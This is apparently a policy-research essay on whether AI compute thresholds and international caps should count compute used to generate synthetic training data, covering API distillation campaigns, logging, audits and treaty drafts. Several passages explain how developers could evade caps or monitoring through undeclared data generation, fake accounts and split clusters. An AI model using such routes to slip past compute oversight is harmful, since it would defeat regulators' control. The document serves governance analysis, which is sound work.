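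The largest campaign comes to 1.5 per cent of the threshold on the lower estimate and 15 per cent on the higher one. Alibaba's exchanges would have needed to average about 330,000 tokens each to reach 10^25 FLOP with this teacher. Counting generation compute would therefore change a distilled model's classification only if the model's total compute was already fairly close to the threshold.

The exchanges may be far more valuable than their compute suggests. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Epoch AI's figure of 4 billion tokens to distil DeepSeek-R1 would be 800,000 exchanges at 5,000 tokens each. Collecting that many would take less than seven hours at the peak rate Anthropic reports for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

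Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected US officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. But if it has overstated them, the compute used to generate the data was even smaller.

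Counting generation compute is therefore a poor way to regulate API distillation. A regulator would learn more from testing the student model, or from finding out which model's outputs it was trained on, than from adding 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. The count matters much more for data on the scale of pre-training.

### Why generation is hard to see

A large pre-training run is hard to hide because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly for weeks. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pre-training by tracking the scarce resources it needs, especially chips and energy. Caputo expects oversight to become more diffuse and complicated if companies improve their models in other ways.

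Generation is easier to spread out than training because each copy of the teacher can run on its own small group of machines, with no connection to the others. In the worked example, training the student takes about 1.9 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 2,600 chips for a month. Generating the data at 10 per cent of peak takes about 22 million chip-hours, or 2,600 chips for a year. The developer could divide those chips among ten sites, or use capacity its customers leave idle at night.

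Generation on this scale still uses a lot of hardware, so a regulator could notice the chips. The regulator would find it hard to tell what they were being used for, because a model runs in much the same way when it writes training data as when it answers customers. The difference is in what the company later does with the text, which may be years afterwards, when it no longer has the logs.

Timing can also make the compute used for synthetic pre-training data easier to count. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts. If a developer has already generated its synthetic pre-training data by then, it can look up the compute used, but it still has to forecast the compute for training and for rollouts, which the model produces later.

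### What the evidence can show

The developer's logs are the best evidence because they can include the tokens the teacher model read, the samples the developer rejected and the text that came from a cache. The AI Act already requires developers to document the compute used in training. To check the generation total, the Commission would also need records linking each batch of generated text to a dataset, and each dataset to a model.

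Erben and colleagues list the records that developers should keep, including chip allocation, utilisation, training time and model architecture. The list doesn't include generated or rejected tokens, which fits the study's recommendation to leave most generation out of the count. The Commission would need a longer list to enforce its own rule. Even then, developers write the logs themselves and could leave out a batch.

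A regulator can also compare the architecture estimate with the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat an implausible gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of non-compliance. They suggest adding a third estimate based on the energy used in training. Comparing the estimates can expose mistakes and careless underreporting, but they acknowledge that it can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the figures.

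For generation, this check can raise false alarms and can miss unreported compute. When the hardware estimate for Olmo 3's rollouts assumed 50 per cent utilisation, it was about a hundred times the architecture estimate, so an honest developer could look suspicious. A developer that generated its data on separate chips and reported only the training cluster could get two estimates that agreed closely, even though both left out the compute used for generation. The comparison is useful only if the regulator knows which chips and jobs it covers.

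Cloud companies have independent records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. Erben and colleagues explain that long use of tens of thousands of closely connected chips suggests a large training run. Generating data has no such signature, but the records still give an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used on the rented chips. A developer that honestly reports 10^23 FLOP of generation could ask its cloud provider to confirm that it never rented enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP.

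The coverage of these records is incomplete. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, a customer can use several cloud companies, and some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary system in which developers request the records as proof of compliance.

More detailed monitoring would also affect users' privacy. *Beyond Training* contrasts long training jobs, booked by large, identifiable customers, with the huge number of small, often automated requests that a running model receives. Unlike monitoring a training run, inspecting those requests reveals what individual people ask a model.

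The company that runs the API knows the number of tokens and the size of the model, so it can calculate the compute used to generate purchased text better than anyone else. But it may struggle to recognise which customers are collecting training data. Anthropic notes that a typical distillation prompt can look harmless on its own, and the pattern appears only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with unrelated requests.

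Anthropic's own figures for Alibaba show how uncertain such counts can be. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, it reported 151 million for May to July. The campaign may have grown very quickly over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

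Test scores provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's records. More pre-training compute has tended to produce better scores, so a regulator can roughly estimate a model's compute from its scores. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models whose developers report totals clearly below the threshold. A surprisingly high score might be due to undeclared generation, but it might also be due to better algorithms or a very strong teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, owed most of its AIME score to reinforcement learning that took only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who estimated its compute from that score would probably have suspected a large hidden training run. The method would also miss generation that used a lot of compute but did little to improve the student model.

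Whistleblowers can explain what technical records leave unclear, such as why a company ran a job or whether a manager removed rejected samples from the total. EU whistleblower protection already applies to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues discuss protection for employees of AI developers and cloud companies. Employees of data vendors matter too, because they may be the only people who know how many samples the vendor rejected. Few employees know a model's full total, however, so their reports are most useful for helping a regulator decide which records to request.

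Chips could eventually log their own activity for inspectors to examine. Erben and colleagues think this could detect many kinds of underreporting, but wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available and that using it comprehensively would take a global effort.

### Logging every workload

The company-wide log that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would supply much of the missing record. It would label each job as research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. For inference, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company would classify the work by whether it improves capabilities and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check these figures.

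Most data generation would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include generating and filtering data, and classify reinforcement learning rollouts as internal inference. Failed experiments in data generation would count too, although the European Commission leaves them out of a model's total. Counting them is reasonable for a log that measures how much effort a company puts into improving its models, whether or not the effort succeeds.

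Customer conversations count as customer service until a company trains on them, or on a model's paraphrases of them. They then move into a separate category called "trained on". In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers takes 21 per cent of a company's compute, including 2 percentage points in this category. They count these 2 points as capabilities work, along with the 64 per cent that goes directly to capabilities research. This is the same as counting only the selected conversations in the earlier example.

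Although the published shares would be in chip-hours, the log would contain most of what a regulator needs to calculate the compute used for generation in FLOP. Each inference entry records the model and the number of tokens, so the regulator would only need to find the model's active parameter count and allow for cached text. The research entries also list the datasets each job used, which could help connect generated text to the model that trained on it.

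The log entries would need updating, because a company may decide to train on a conversation months after it took place. The log would also need accurate labels and would have to cover computing outside the company's own systems. Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to carry legal liability, and they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditor.

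A 6 per cent error is acceptable for judging whether a company has slowed its research, but it may be too large for judging a single model. If a company uses 10^27 FLOP in a year, the error is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the EU threshold. The auditor would have to check that model's entries much more closely than the company's overall shares.

Purchased text would still be hard to trace. The seller's log would record the generation as serving a customer, and the seller usually wouldn't know whether the buyer trained on the text. The buyer's log would show the training but not the generation. An auditor would need both companies' records to connect the two. In the cases Anthropic describes, the seller is American and the buyers are Chinese, so no single regulator is likely to get both.

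## Does the answer change when the threshold is a hard cap?

Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data matters more under a hard cap than under a reporting threshold, because developers respond to the two differently. A developer who wants a better model can cross a reporting threshold and take on the extra duties, so a partial count misclassifies some models but has little effect on how companies train. In the EU, the Commission can correct some of those mistakes by designating models. But Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model.

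A developer can't legally cross a cap. Companies that want to compete will train right up to it, and can then improve their models only with methods that don't count. If generating synthetic data doesn't count, they will use more compute for it. A regulator also has less chance to correct a mistake afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a treaty with a cap. As MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model.

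### Spending beyond the limit

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP counts only updates. A developer uses all of it to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters, trained before the cap took effect, writes 2 trillion of those tokens. The developer can improve that text by having the teacher write more and keeping only the best:

| Samples kept | Tokens written | Generation (FLOP) | Counted total | Actual total |
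|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| One in 10 | 20 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| One in 100 | 200 trillion | 8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |

At the chip price assumed earlier, and with chips running at 10 per cent of peak speed, the compute in the last row would cost about $450 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more than ten times that on research compute in 2024.

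If the cap covers the sum of updates and generation, the developer has to give up some updates to pay for generation. Let r again be the ratio of generation to updates, and g the factor by which the synthetic data makes training more efficient. With a cap of C, the developer can afford C ÷ (1 + r) of updates, which are worth g × C ÷ (1 + r) of ordinary training. So:

- Under a cap on updates alone, generation improves the model whenever g is greater than 1.
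- Under a cap on the sum, it improves the model only when g is greater than 1 + r.

Under a cap on the sum of training and generation compute, keeping one sample in 10 would be worthwhile only if it made the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and keeping one in 100 only if it made the run nine times as efficient. A ninefold gain is hardly plausible when only 12 per cent of the training text is synthetic, so the cap would discourage such heavy selection without a special rule against it.

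But neither cap would prevent improvements to data that take little compute. Having a 3-billion-parameter model rewrite 8 trillion tokens of web text, as in the earlier estimate for Trinity Large, would use only half a per cent of the cap. Finke (2026) similarly argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that caps on training compute in general would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

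### How much capability could generation add?

The clearest evidence that a model can learn from search comes from games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero when it searched before each move, and 3,055 when its network chose moves without search. After training on the results of its searches, the network could play without searching almost as well as the earlier version that had used search to beat the European champion, which was rated 3,144.

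Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and search in the game of Hex. With ten times as much training compute, a system needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. For language models, *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

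Whether such a gain lasts depends on where the developer uses the compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes running a model for longer when it serves users from running it for longer as part of training. Ord argues that longer runs for users would undermine governance based on training thresholds. The effects of longer runs in training are less certain, but could include a form of recursive self-improvement. A model uses extra compute to find better answers, the developer trains it to give those answers directly, and the improved model repeats the process.

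Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters solves each of a million hard problems in one attempt out of 1,000, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Making 1,000 attempts at every problem takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and produces about a million correct solutions. Training on them takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so generation uses about 333 times as much compute as training. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP counted training but not generation, the whole process would use less than a thousandth of the allowance. If the model then solves similar problems in one attempt out of 100, the next million solutions will take a tenth as much compute to generate.

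This works only if the developer can recognise the correct attempts. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do so almost perfectly, but a grader that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad answers would accept about ten of them for every good one. The method is therefore most promising in mathematics and programming, and much less promising for tasks such as judging a long-term plan, where nobody can check the answer quickly.

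More sampling also has diminishing returns. A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts takes a thousand times as much compute as one it solves once in a thousand, and a problem it never solves provides no correct solutions.

The cap on updates also limits the student's size. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens can have at most 111 billion active parameters. A student of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from better teachers. Better data loosens the size limit somewhat, because the developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens.

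These limits may still allow dangerous systems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a cap on how well base models predict text, which would also leave post-training unrestricted. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable successors. Their forecast has no experimental support, but a cap is supposed to prevent this kind of outcome.

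### What the cap proposals count

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware controls that could enforce a cap and refers to the FLOP used "during training". Neither wording makes clear whether the compute used to generate training data counts.

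MIRI's draft treaty is more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train existing models.

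The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include reinforcement learning and iterative self-play, so the compute used for rollouts seems to count. A teacher model that generates text in advance doesn't optimise any parameters, so its compute seems not to count.

Whether rollouts count can determine whether a training run is legal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the draft's limit for further training. If generating rollouts made up 89 per cent of that compute, as it did for the customer-service agent, the updates alone would total about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit.

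The draft also lets companies keep running models that predate the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their outputs could be used to train new models. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 H100s. Running at 10 per cent of peak speed, it would need about two days to generate the 4 billion tokens needed to distil DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on those tokens would take less than a tenth of the compute that requires approval.

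This gap is fairly harmless if the teacher model is harmless too. R1 probably is, since anyone can already download it. The gap would be more serious for the stronger models that companies release before a treaty takes effect.

Other provisions in the draft could also restrict data generation. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers must report all their training code and data and may use only approved techniques. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so officials could leave some forms of it off the approved list. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds.

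MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are partly a bet that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to create superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available at the start of the treaty. Generating more synthetic data could raise data quality after the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues also warn that innovations making "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" would be a major risk to the agreement.

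In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP but counts far more compute toward it. He argues for AI tools that lack at least one of three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The cap is a backstop to prevent superintelligence. A model's training total includes every computation that could have changed the model, including data preparation, and a distilled model's total also includes the larger model's training. The count goes back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input.

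Under this definition, the student in the earlier worked example would have a total of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 13 times the compute used to update its weights. The compute used to generate samples that an automatic grader rejects would seem to count, because the choice of samples depended on them, but the compute used to train entire models that a developer then discards on human judgement would not.

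Aguirre's definition is the most complete, but the compute it counts accumulates from one model to the next. If a company spent 10^26 FLOP on each new model and trained each one on its predecessor's output, the tenth would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP even though the models never got bigger.

Aguirre also proposes a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. This would do little to restrict the generation of synthetic data, because a system running at that speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

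Other proposals contain little about where training data comes from. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including Aguirre's and MIRI's, and sorts their enforcement measures into 34 kinds. None deals specifically with synthetic data, though some, such as reports on how companies use their compute, could help track it.

### What counting generation would cost

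A cap on training normally leaves people free to use existing models. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes this as a feature of many proposals, including its own. If generating synthetic data counts toward the cap, any cluster that runs a model could be adding to a future model's training compute.

Inspectors would also lose one of their most useful technical tests. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so MIRI's draft would let officials slow the connections between chips until a cluster can run models but not train them. Such a cluster can still generate training data.

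Distinguishing training data from ordinary output would be especially hard under a treaty, because a company's own government might help it cheat. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor and control how companies run models and finds none adequate against a highly capable state.

Saved customer conversations would also be a problem under a cap on the sum of training compute and data-generation compute. If a company had already used its whole allowance, training on even a few of them would put the model over the limit.

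Safety research also relies on generated data. For example, developers train models on synthetic examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals. Generating these usually takes little compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^21 FLOP to write a million examples of 10,000 tokens each, which is 0.02 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP cap. But a company at the cap would have to give up a little capability training for every safety example, so it might do less safety work.

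An exemption would remove that incentive, and MIRI's draft already lets officials exempt safety evaluations and other activities they consider safe. But officials would then have to judge what each dataset is for, which isn't always obvious. Detailed examples of hacking, for instance, can help a developer train a model to refuse hacking requests or to carry them out.

### One cap, two caps or a ban on strong teachers

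A regulator could cap the total compute used for training updates and data generation, cap each separately, or cap only the updates and ban developers from training on the output of any model above the cap. The table applies these three rules to four cases, with each cap set at 10^25 FLOP.

| Case | Updates (FLOP) | Generation (FLOP) | Cap on the sum | Separate caps | Updates cap and teacher ban |
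|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text rewritten by a small model | 9 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Worked example, with a teacher trained on 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Small model fine-tuned on text from a 10^26 teacher | 4 × 10^24 | 10^21 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Heavy search by a model below the cap | 9 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

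Only the teacher ban prevents a small model from learning from a much stronger one with little compute. Like the ancestry rule, it needs little information. But it would affect many people besides frontier developers. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described distillation from major companies' models as a common research practice, largely seen as legitimate if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

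The ban would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about two years a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher as good as today's 10^26 FLOP model, and the ban would not apply to it.

A cap on the sum of generation and update compute is better at preventing heavy search, but enforcing it depends on the figure for generation, which is less reliable. If inspectors can't agree on that figure, they can't tell whether a company broke the cap. With separate caps, they can enforce the one on updates while the generation figure is still in dispute. If the two caps are equal, the total can be at most twice the cap on updates. Separate caps are less flexible, though, because a developer who trains agents may need a lot of generation and few updates, and couldn't move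 unused allowance from one to the other.

A simpler alternative is to leave generation out of the count and compensate with a lower cap on updates. This works poorly against heavy search, which needs few updates, and a lower cap is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Caps may have to come down anyway. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which backslashN considers very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

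Separate caps seem the most practical way to include generation, with a teacher ban for any model that regulators consider too dangerous to copy. But a generation cap for each model would miss data that a company stores without assigning it to a model. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a cap can build up unused improvements and then advance very quickly when the cap ends. A stock of synthetic data could have the same effect under the treaty Finke envisages, in which governments raise the limit in steps. An annual limit on each company's generation would also restrict that stock.
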